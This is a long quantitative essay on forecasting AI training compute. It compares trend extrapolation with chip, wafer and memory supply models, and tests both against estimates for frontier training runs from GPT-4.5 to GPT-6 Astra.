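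On the same day, SK Hynix said that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Signed agreements cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The rest of the claim depends on orders still under negotiation, and buyers often ask for more than they need during a shortage. Wei told investors in July that each TSMC customer gives him an honest number but that "all the truth together is not a truth", and he allows for this in TSMC's own planning.

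SK Hynix also controls part of the supply it describes as fixed. It plans to finish the shells of new factories early but open their clean rooms in phases and install equipment as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. Its forecast of a shortage to 2030 therefore depends partly on its own investment, much as packaging supply in 2023 depended on TSMC's plans.

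Some customers have begun to use less memory per chip by switching from stacks of 12 dies to stacks of 8, which SK Hynix attributes to the shortage. The same number of dies then fills 1.5 times as many stacks, each with a third less memory, although larger dies in the next generation will offset some of the loss. If memory limits chip production, a forecaster who assumes 288 GB per chip could underestimate chip output by as much as a third.

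### When the constraint moves

Dean's forecast proved wrong about wafers within a year, but its total for 2026 is on course to be only slightly too low. A forecast can neglect an input and still be nearly right about total output, as long as that input has some spare capacity.

Suppose there is enough packaging for 10 million AI chips in the first year and enough wafers for 18 million. Packaging capacity doubles every year, while the wafer supply grows 30% a year. A forecaster who models only packaging correctly predicts 10 million chips in the first year and 20 million in the second. The forecast for the third year is 40 million, but there are only enough wafers for about 30 million. The forecast for the fourth is 80 million, about twice the real output. The forecaster can't foresee the shortage from the first two years' results, because the model doesn't include the shrinking surplus of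 wafers.

AI's use of N3 could follow a similar path. An analyst on the July call cited a TSMC chart showing combined N5 and N3 capacity growing about 25% a year to 2027, and Wei replied that the figure was now higher. If N3 output grows 25% in 2027 and AI's share rises to 86%, the number of N3 wafers for AI grows about 1.8-fold, more than the 1.65-fold growth in chip production that Dean assumed. If N3 output grows another 25% in 2028, the number of wafers for AI can grow at most 1.45-fold, even if AI uses all of them. A forecast that ignored wafer supply could therefore hold through 2027 but be too high for 2028, unless N2 has taken over enough AI chip production by then.

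## The largest training runs of 2025 and 2026 against the trend

Two forecasts from 2024 differed sharply on how much training runs would grow. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected training compute to keep growing about 3.2-fold a year, or half an order of magnitude. He expected the largest training cluster to grow at the same rate, from about 100,000 H100e and 100 megawatts in 2024 to a million H100e and one gigawatt in 2026. He thought total spending on AI computing would grow more slowly, roughly doubling each year.

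A LessWrong post, *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, argued that the supply of electricity to data centres would limit growth. The largest data centres of the time drew 100 to 150 megawatts. The post assumed that GPT-5 would need 250,000 GPUs, ten times as many as GPT-4, and about 250 megawatts. Another tenfold increase would need 2.5 gigawatts, and no data centre that large existed. If building one took four years, the number of GPUs in the largest run could grow only 1.8-fold a year. Combining this with the post's figure for hardware improvement gives growth in training compute of about 2.3-fold a year.

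The post initially put the probability of a significant slowdown directly after GPT-5 at 33%, then lowered it to 15% after commenters objected that developers could split one run across several sites, as Google had already done with Gemini.

### GPT-5 and the move to post-training

Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times more training compute than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that another such step would have required about 1e27 FLOP for GPT-5. A commenter on the prediction market *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* reached the same number from the industry trend, by starting at Grok 3's 4.6e26 FLOP and doubling it every five months. Neither forecast allowed for GPT-5 using less compute than the model before it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's median estimate of its training compute is near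 5e25 FLOP, so the trend forecast, made only a few months earlier, was about twenty times too high.

*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) attributes the drop to advances in post-training, the second of two stages of training. In the first, pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training much more productive, and Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. A model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could then be matched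 with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold figure is rough, is based on limited data, and varies between benchmarks.

This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size. Epoch AI argues that post-training a larger model takes more experiments, time and specially prepared tasks, and that OpenAI was under pressure to release a model because Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023.

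OpenAI also had too few chips to spare for a training run on the old trend. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the company had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a 1e27 FLOP training run would take at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for about three months. He called using around half of the company's GPUs for one run "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also had to serve customers and run experiments.

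That shortage does not explain a run as small as GPT-5's. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, about 14,500 H100s could perform 5e25 FLOP in 100 days. That is less than 4% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2024, and OpenAI's total grew 4.5-fold during 2025. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that by December the largest single data centre could complete that many runs in a month, which is nearly the compute used to train Grok 4. Forecasters with a correct wafer count or a correctly fitted curve would still have expected a larger GPT-5, because the change was in how OpenAI chose to use its chips.

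### How large was GPT-4.5?

The size of the drop depends on GPT-4.5's training compute, for which the published figures conflict. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4e25 FLOP, marked as low-precision, but Epoch AI's cost estimates suggest a much larger run. The article on GPT-5 uses $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training as an illustration, but a footnote puts the cost only slightly below Grok 4's $500 million, and Epoch AI's study of OpenAI's spending gives about $400 million.

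In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, so GPT-4.5 must have used 100,000 or fewer. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's large run of 2024 lasted 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September. The table converts each figure to compute, assuming $2 per H100-hour, 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation.

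| Basis for GPT-4.5 | Training compute | GPT-5 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list of large models | 6.4e25 FLOP | 78% |
| $200 million | 1.4e26 FLOP | 35% |
| $400 million | 2.9e26 FLOP | 17% |
| 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days (upper limit) | 3.1e26 to 5.7e26 FLOP | 9–16% |

Training with 8-bit numbers would double the upper limit. The higher figures fit the other evidence better. Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, and it could hardly be so confident if the two differed by only a fifth. The AI Futures Project's guess that no leading company had substantially exceeded GPT-4.5 makes sense if GPT-4.5 used 3e26 FLOP or more, but not if it used 6.4e25, because Grok 3 would then have used seven times as much compute.

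If GPT-4.5's training compute was near the top of its estimated range, it matched Grok 4's as early as February 2025, and the record did not rise for at least a year. If it was near the bottom, xAI was the only developer that kept the largest training runs on trend. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's largest model of mid-2025, used 1.5e26 FLOP, less than a third of Grok 4's compute, but labels this estimate speculative.

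### The runs of 2026

OpenAI has disclosed more about Astra's hardware than developers usually do. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas. OpenAI's Aidan Clark said that these GPUs did the pre-training, according to 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang identified them as Grace Blackwells. (The article on his statement, PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, at one point turns them into 100,000 server racks. At 72 GPUs per rack, that would be nearly as much computing power as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.)

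The disclosure does not include a FLOP count. A Grace Blackwell GPU has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so 100,000 of them equal 250,000 H100e. Running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform 1.7e27 FLOP with 8-bit numbers or 8.6e26 with 16-bit numbers. The 8-bit figure is more likely because 8-bit training now seems to be widespread among developers. The run length is an assumption, the disclosure gives no upper limit for "more than 100,000" GPUs, and these estimates exclude post-training.

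Outsiders can only guess how much compute Anthropic used to train Claude Mythos, which it announced in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as speculating, based on Anthropic's total computing power, that the model took around 1e27 FLOP. A comment under the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* reaches a similar figure from the 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing that each leading company had in late 2025. If 300 megawatts of that went to one run, it would power 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Over three months, at 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision, those chips would perform 1.3e27 FLOP. The commenter thought about 1e27 reasonable for both Mythos and Spud, an OpenAI model then in development.

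The next table sets these numbers against fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in July 2025.

| Model | Training compute | Status of the figure | Fivefold growth from Grok 4 | Factor error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | 1e27 to 1.3e27 FLOP | Guess from the company's total computing power | 1.7e27 FLOP | 0.6–0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 1.7e27 FLOP (8-bit) or 8.6e26 (16-bit) | Calculated from disclosed GPUs and an assumed 100 days | 3.2e27 FLOP | 0.5 or 0.3 |
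| Claude Fable, Gemini 4 | – | Undisclosed | – | – |
| Grok 5 | – | Still unreleased in November 2026 | – | – |

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes 1e27 FLOP as roughly what Epoch AI's longer trend would give for Mythos, though it notes that there are no reliable estimates for recent models. The approximation is fair, since a factor of 0.6 amounts to a delay of about four months. Astra looks further behind. If OpenAI trained it on exactly 100,000 GPUs in 8-bit, the run would have had to last about six months to reach the fivefold-a-year curve. But one undisclosed run at Google or Anthropic could close that gap.

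The Mythos guess is also a flawed test of supply models because, like them, it multiplies a company's computing power by an assumed share. Scoring a supply model against it partly compares an assumption with itself. Astra's GPU count doesn't have this problem, but the FLOP figure derived from it still depends on an assumed run length.

### What counts as one training run

The definition of training compute mattered little before 2024, because pre-training made up most of the total and most new flagship models came from a new pre-training run. Since then, pre-training's share of the total has fallen, and a smaller proportion of new flagship models have come from a new run.

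Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to estimate because the model has to generate many attempts at each task. Generating them is the same kind of work as serving users, so a cluster may achieve a different utilisation than it does in pre-training. Epoch AI does not apply its benchmark-based method to reasoning models, because they also use extra compute when they answer and their scores may relate differently to training compute. It gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 or o3.

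Developers can use a large model to generate synthetic training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. If, hypothetically, GPT-4.5 had generated data for GPT-5, adding GPT-4.5's 2.9e26 FLOP would raise GPT-5's total nearly sevenfold, from 5e25 to 3.4e26 FLOP, and GPT-5's total would exceed GPT-4.5's. If GPT-4.5 had generated data for five models, the same 2.9e26 FLOP would be counted in all five totals.

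Developers also build several releases on one pre-trained model. The AI Futures Project thinks GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably share a base, and the LessWrong post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* makes a similar guess about Anthropic's Opus models from 4.0 onwards. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so if GPT-5 shares its base, much of the compute that a chart places at GPT-5's release in August 2025 was used at least fifteen months earlier. Epoch AI's list of large models counts variants of one base only once, which avoids inflating the number of large runs but leaves open which release's total should include later post-training.

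Some runs never become public, because a developer may abandon a large run or use the model only internally. When companies do comment on a run's size, they tend to rule sizes out rather than state them. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025).

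The trend continued, slowed or stopped, depending on the definition. The table uses the 8-bit figure for Astra and Epoch AI's median for GPT-5.

| Quantity | From | To | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run on Epoch AI's public record | Grok 4, July 2025 | Grok 4, September 2026 | none |
| Largest run, including the calculated figure for Astra | Grok 4, July 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 2.9× |
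| OpenAI's largest run | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 3.5× |
| OpenAI's numbered models | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.4× |
| OpenAI's numbered models | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 27× |
| Most of the best-performing models | GPT-4, March 2023 | September 2025 | under 1.6× |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's observation that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. The fivefold trend describes the largest runs, which did not reliably produce the best models in 2025. Training compute for the leading products fell below that trend well before GPT-5, but total research computing showed no such break. OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than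 GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

The definition in the second row is the most useful for forecasting the largest run, and it suggests a slowdown. This is weak evidence because it compares only two models. If Astra's pre-training lasted 165 days instead of 100, growth since Grok 4 would be about 4.5-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's interval for the long-run trend.

### How the forecasts did

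Aschenbrenner's compute trend line, starting from GPT-4, gives 3.0e26 FLOP for the date of Grok 4 and 1.15e27 FLOP for the date of Astra. The first is off by a factor of 1.6, and the second by a factor of 1.5 if the 8-bit figure for Astra is used. Few forecasts of the largest run have been more accurate two years ahead. The same line was almost seven times too high for OpenAI's main model in August 2025.

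The clusters he forecast were not ready on time. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026, built by Amazon for Anthropic in Indiana, had 1.1 gigawatts of power, as he had forecast, and about 700,000 H100e. But Astra's run is known to have used only about 250,000 H100e, a quarter of the million he expected in the largest training cluster. His compute forecast still held because a million H100s would have needed only 33 days in 16-bit to perform 1.15e27 FLOP, and a quarter as many can do it in 67 days in 8-bit. He also wrongly expected the largest clusters to grow clearly faster than the industry as a whole. The world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, close to the 2.9-fold yearly growth from Grok 4 to Astra.

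The slowdown post had the order of events backwards for OpenAI, whose training run shrank with GPT-5 and became much larger afterwards. Its literal claim, about the number of GPUs, looks more accurate across the industry. xAI already had about 100,000 H100s when it trained Grok 3, and eighteen months later OpenAI announced a run on a little over 100,000 GPUs as a milestone. Most of the growth in training compute between those runs came from faster chips and probably from 8-bit numbers.

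Electricity was not the reason, however. Astra's run drew about 250 megawatts, assuming the roughly 400,000 GPUs per gigawatt planned for OpenAI's Texas site. The post had assigned the same amount to GPT-5, and OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in total by the end of 2025. The post also supposed that a site of a gigawatt or more would take years to build, and one was running about two years later. Its author had come to think the slowdown unlikely, so the post deserves little credit for being partly right and would have deserved little blame for being wrong.

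The data for 2026 also can't be used to tell which of the two growth rates is right. Over the fourteen months from Grok 4 to Astra, 3.2-fold and 2.3-fold yearly growth lead to compute estimates that differ by a factor of about 1.4. That is smaller than the factor-of-two uncertainty from not knowing whether OpenAI trained in 8-bit or 16-bit precision.

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, and this proved correct within a year. No FLOP estimate is needed to confirm it, because OpenAI said that Astra was its largest run. Epoch AI's first reason was that OpenAI would soon have many more chips, which it did. Its second was that post-training could not keep using so little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training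 after eight months. Tripling post-training would then double the total compute, and larger pre-training would again be worth the compute it used. Clark's remark that the 100,000 GPUs did pre-training is consistent with this explanation. But OpenAI has not published how much post-training Astra received or why it enlarged the run, so the second reason is plausible but unconfirmed.

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that nobody would do a new 1e27 FLOP pre-training run until 2027. Astra's GPUs could reach that total in 58 days with 8-bit numbers or 116 days with 16-bit numbers, so his estimate was probably some months too late.

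Epoch AI also expected growth to return to its earlier trend, "though perhaps not for long". Whether OpenAI's growth has done so depends on the disputed estimate for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's largest run grew about 3.2-fold a year between GPT-4.5 and Astra if GPT-4.5 took 2.9e26 FLOP, well short of fivefold, but nearly ninefold a year if it took 6.4e25. The next large cluster may provide a clearer test. Huang said that another 400,000 GPUs were coming online for OpenAI, which would equal a million H100e if they are also Blackwells. A 100-day run on all of them would perform 6.9e27 FLOP in 8-bit. To stay on the fivefold curve from Grok 4, OpenAI would have to release the resulting model by about the end of February 2027.

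## Joining chip supply to the largest training run

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, the rate given in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The second rate can stay above the first for years because the largest run uses only a small part of the world's chips:

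largest run = chip stock × lab share × run share × peak speed × utilisation × run time

Lab share is one developer's fraction of the world's chips, and run share is the fraction of that developer's chips used in its largest training run. A stock counted in H100 equivalents (H100e) already includes the gain from faster chips, so the peak speed per unit is always that of an H100.

The terms' annual growth factors also multiply. If the stock grows 2.5-fold and runs become 1.4 times longer each year, training compute grows 3.5-fold a year with both shares constant. The product of the two shares has to rise 1.14-fold a year for compute to grow fourfold, and 1.43-fold for it to grow fivefold.

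Over a longer period, the shares had to rise faster. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled every 10 months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Fivefold annual growth in training compute then leaves a factor of about 1.55 a year for larger shares and smaller number formats, or about nine over five years. Neither can keep contributing indefinitely, because a share cannot exceed 100% and each halving of the number format can happen only once.

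### Lab share

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the total computing power that five developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The last two columns show each estimate as a share of the 20 million H100e sold by then, and of the 16 million that would have been running if installation took one quarter.

| Developer | H100e used | 90% interval | Share of chips sold | Share of chips running |
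|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 8.7% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 7.9% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.1% | 3.8% |

The five together used less than 40% of the running chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that puts a single company's share at 10 to 40%, but that range measures chips owned rather than chips used. Google owned about a quarter of the world's chips and, by its own account, gave about half of its computing to its cloud business. DeepMind had to share the rest with search, advertising and other internal uses.

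OpenAI's figure is based on the company's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to H100e by assuming that OpenAI received Nvidia's chips in the same proportions as other buyers. The result depends heavily on the mix. With servers and other equipment included, an H100 takes about 1,450 watts, while a GB200, a Blackwell chip, takes about 2,090 watts and has 2.5 times the computing power. The 1.9 gigawatts would therefore support 1.3 million H100e if all the chips were H100s and 2.3 million if they were all GB200s.

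As a check, Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's fleet from the company's spending on cloud computing. For the end of 2025, this method gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024, it gives 506,000, compared with 384,000 from power. The spending estimates imply that OpenAI's computing power grew 3.2-fold in 2025 and its share of the world's chips grew 1.1-fold, while the power estimates imply 4.5-fold and 1.55-fold. A forecaster who wants to extrapolate growth in the lab share has only one year of data for the best-documented company, and the two methods give different growth rates for that year.

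The evidence for Anthropic's figure is even weaker. The figure comes from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could explain the difference, and Amazon's Indiana campus alone supplied Anthropic with about 470,000 H100e, so a total above a million H100e is plausible.

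### Run share

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on computing to serve customers. About a tenth of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of its released models. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the calculation for Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed comparable figures when they listed their shares in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. They probably account for a larger share of the operations performed than of spending, because experiments often leave chips idle between jobs.

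The run share in the formula is the fraction of a developer's chips in use while the run is going, so it also differs from a share of yearly spending. A run that uses a third of a developer's chips for four months has a run share of a third, but it uses only about a ninth of a year's computing. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily between the year-end estimates, it had about 200,000 H100e in mid-2024, which gives a run share of 20 to 50%.

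The share was much lower for GPT-6 Astra. The 100,000 Blackwells that OpenAI disclosed equal about 250,000 H100e. Epoch AI lists the same capacity for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, from late December 2025 until the next increase in late May 2026. OpenAI probably used the whole site for the run during those five months. The site made up 14% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, or 10% at the end of March 2026 if its fleet was still growing fourfold a year.

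xAI went the other way. It had the smallest fleet of the five developers and set the record twice, because it put so much of the fleet into one model. The next table therefore multiplies the two shares. It interpolates the world's stock for mid-2024 and extends it at the latest growth rate for early 2026.

| Run | Chips in the run | World chip stock at the time | Lab share × run share |
|---|---|---|---|
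| GPT-4.5, mid-2024 | 40,000–100,000 H100e | 3.3 million | 1.2–3.0% |
| Grok 3, end of 2024 | about 100,000 | 6.9 million | 1.4% |
| Grok 4, spring 2025 | up to 200,000 | 9.6 million | up to 2.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, early 2026 | about 250,000 | 25 million | 1.0% |

The combined share has stayed between 1 and 3% while its parts changed by much larger factors, and it has not risen since 2024. If it no longer grows, the largest training run can grow only as fast as the chip stock, unless runs get longer or use smaller number formats. That would explain the slower growth from Grok 4 to Astra.

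An example shows how much room a developer has. Suppose OpenAI had put half of its 1.7 million H100e into one run at the end of 2025:

850,000 × 1e15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds = 2.9e27 FLOP

This is about six times the training compute of Grok 4, and would be twelve times with 8-bit numbers. Serving customers took about half of OpenAI's computing that year, so the run would have left none for other research for 100 days. If final runs instead got 9.6% of research computing, as in 2024, the same fleet could perform 2.1e27 FLOP of final training in a year with 8-bit numbers. The calculated figure for Astra is 1.7e27 FLOP.

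### Run length

Since 2020, training runs for the five largest language models at each date have become about 1.4 times as long each year, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 1.5. Epoch AI, which fitted this trend to 38 models, expects runs to stop lengthening at around nine months. If a run must end on a fixed date, making it longer means starting earlier, with worse chips and algorithms. If these improve at a combined continuous rate r, a run of length L achieves results proportional to L × e^(−rL), which is largest when L = 1/r. Algorithms that become three times as efficient each year and hardware that delivers 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year give r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate.

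On the historical trend, runs would reach that limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in run length may slow sooner. In a white paper with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI expected run length to grow only 10 to 20% a year through 2030, because developers want to release models often. Astra's five months at Abilene also suggest slower growth, since GPT-4.5 took three to five and a half months two years earlier. If runs lengthen by 15% a year and the stock grows 2.5-fold, the combined share must rise 1.4- to 1.7-fold a year for training compute to keep growing four- to fivefold.

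### How long a developer's share can grow

The International AI Safety Report says that big companies could keep scaling in the near term by taking a larger share of the chip stock. In May 2026 Epoch AI calculated when they would no longer be able to do this. Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's stock triples, their share grows by a third a year. It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five.

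The squeeze on other users begins before the two companies reach 80% of the stock. In the fifth year of this example, other users' share falls from 37% to 16% while the total stock triples, so their own stock grows only 1.3-fold. Their demand for chips for recommendation systems, smaller models and cloud services presumably keeps rising. The timing is also sensitive to the two growth rates. If the total stock grew 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the past year, instead of threefold, the two companies would reach 80% in just over three years. If the total grew 2.6-fold and the two companies' stock grew only threefold, they would take almost ten years.

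Once a developer can no longer raise its share of the world's computing power, its own computing power can grow only as fast as the world's. Spending by the big cloud companies has been growing about 70% a year, and Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year as the year before. Together, these rates imply that new capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year, which matches the observed rate. Fourfold annual growth would require spending to rise 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of the world's present economic output. Epoch AI concludes that this is possible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

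Spending could grow faster than it has, at least for a while, and demand would support it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a model by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in which the supply of tokens grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand seems to grow about tenfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, by Epoch AI's count.

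However, more money will not bring many more chips in the next year or two. Because 3 nm wafers and memory are scarce, much of the extra money only raises prices. The buyers are also running out of their own cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Faster growth in spending would then depend on money from lenders and shareholders. The objection is stronger for 2028 and later, when extra money can buy more chips from new factories.

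Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect slower spending even then. It argues that investors prefer to scale in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to see the results before paying for the next step. Each step takes longer than the last, because developers who once rented computing later had to order tens of thousands of GPUs and now need new data centres and chip factories. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. If that slowdown is measured in logarithms, fourfold yearly growth would become 1.4- to 1.6-fold.

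Developers can also rent computing power from one another. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone adds a quarter to the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025 and requires no new chips. Such deals are expensive, and long contracts tie up much of the remaining capacity. Epoch AI itself says that the headroom is not freely available.

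The argument also leaves out the run share, which affects forecasts of the largest run. If OpenAI put half of its chips into one run instead of Astra's 10 to 14%, the run could grow about fourfold even if the lab share stayed fixed. That is only one more year of growth on the old trend, and it would leave fewer chips for research and customers.

### Three ways to combine the methods

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to treat chip supply as a ceiling. The forecaster extends the trend and lowers it only where it exceeds what the chips allow, as Epoch AI did in 2024 when it checked the trend for 2030 against its supply ranges. This method can correct only forecasts that are too high, and it has no effect when the ceiling is above the trend.

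*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, a 2025 workshop paper by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, concludes that a shortage of skilled people makes it unlikely that chip factories will allow more than 1e36 FLOP of cumulative computing by 2034. To turn this into a limit on the largest training run, a forecaster has to assume the run's share of that total. A run that takes 1.5% of the chips for 100 days performs about 0.4% of the total if the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, which limits the run to about 4e33 FLOP. That is only about twice the 2e33 FLOP that the largest run would reach at the end of 2034 if training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4.

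The second method is the linked product, in which the forecaster estimates every term of the formula and multiplies them. This makes each assumption visible, but the errors compound. If six inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5 and their errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of 2.7. If all six are off by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 11.

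Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates the compute of the largest training run by multiplying the cost of the largest cluster by performance per dollar and run length. It then estimates how many other models will come close to that amount. In its median scenario, the cluster's cost rises from about $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion in 2030. Epoch AI lowered the 2030 figure from $300 billion in the first draft after adding up the electricity that all the projected models would need. In the final version, they need about 50 gigawatts in 2030, half of what Epoch AI expected for all AI data centres.

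The scenario is meant to continue growth of 4.6-fold a year, but its printed inputs give only 3.4-fold. Going from $3 billion to $200 billion in five years is 2.3-fold a year, which is then multiplied by 1.3 for performance per dollar and 1.13 for run length. The projection's test on past data does not settle which rate is better. Epoch AI used data up to 2022 to predict the number of models above four compute thresholds in 2024, and missed by five models on average. The test extended the trend in training compute directly instead of rebuilding it from costs, so the good result supports trend extrapolation more than the joined model.

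The third method takes a weighted average of the logarithms of a trend forecast T and a supply forecast S:

combined forecast = T^w × S^(1−w)

Averaging the logarithms of the trend and supply forecasts with equal weights gives their geometric mean. This can help when the two forecasts err in opposite directions. If the trend forecast is double the true value and the supply forecast is half of it, the mean is exact. If they are four times and two times the true value, the mean is 2.8 times the true value, which is worse than the supply forecast alone. When the errors are in opposite directions, the mean beats both forecasts only if the larger error, in orders of magnitude, is less than three times the smaller.

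The two forecasts are unlikely to err in opposite directions, because both assume that developers will keep enlarging their training runs. Both were too high when OpenAI used a smaller run for GPT-5. Averaging them is also a mistake if S is a ceiling, because the average would then mix an estimate of how large a run could be with a forecast of how large it will be.

### A retrospective test

A small test can compare the two methods at two dates when a forecaster had published inputs for both. The targets are the training compute of Grok 4 (July 2025, 5e26 FLOP) and Astra (September 2026, 1.7e27 FLOP, assuming 8-bit numbers and 100 days of training).

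The August 2024 trend forecast starts from Gemini Ultra, the largest known training run at the time, and grows 4.1-fold a year. The supply forecast takes its inputs from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* It uses a lab share of 20% and a training time of 4.2 months, the geometric means of the paper's ranges of 10 to 40% and two to nine months. It also uses a run share of 80% and 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers. The chip stock is 4.5 million H100e for the Grok 4 forecast and 9.1 million for the Astra forecast, both from the reconstruction of the supply model's growth rates.

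For April 2025, the trend starts from Grok 3 and grows 4.5-fold a year. The supply forecast is Dean's, which predicted a run of 1e27 FLOP by May 2025 and one of 4e27 FLOP by February 2026. Applying Dean's growth rate for the leading company, 3.4-fold a year, extends the second figure to September.

| Forecast made | Target | Trend | Supply | Equal average in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Grok 4 | 4.7e26 (factor error 1.1) | 6.4e27 (0.08) | 1.7e27 (0.29) |
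| August 2024 | Astra | 2.4e27 (0.71) | 1.3e28 (0.13) | 5.6e27 (0.30) |
| April 2025 | Grok 4 | 8.3e26 (0.60) | 1.0e27 (0.50) | 9.1e26 (0.55) |
| April 2025 | Astra | 4.7e27 (0.36) | 7.8e27 (0.22) | 6.1e27 (0.28) |

The trend was the best of the three in every row. The ceiling method gave the same numbers as the trend because the supply forecast was always higher. The average was always worse than the trend.

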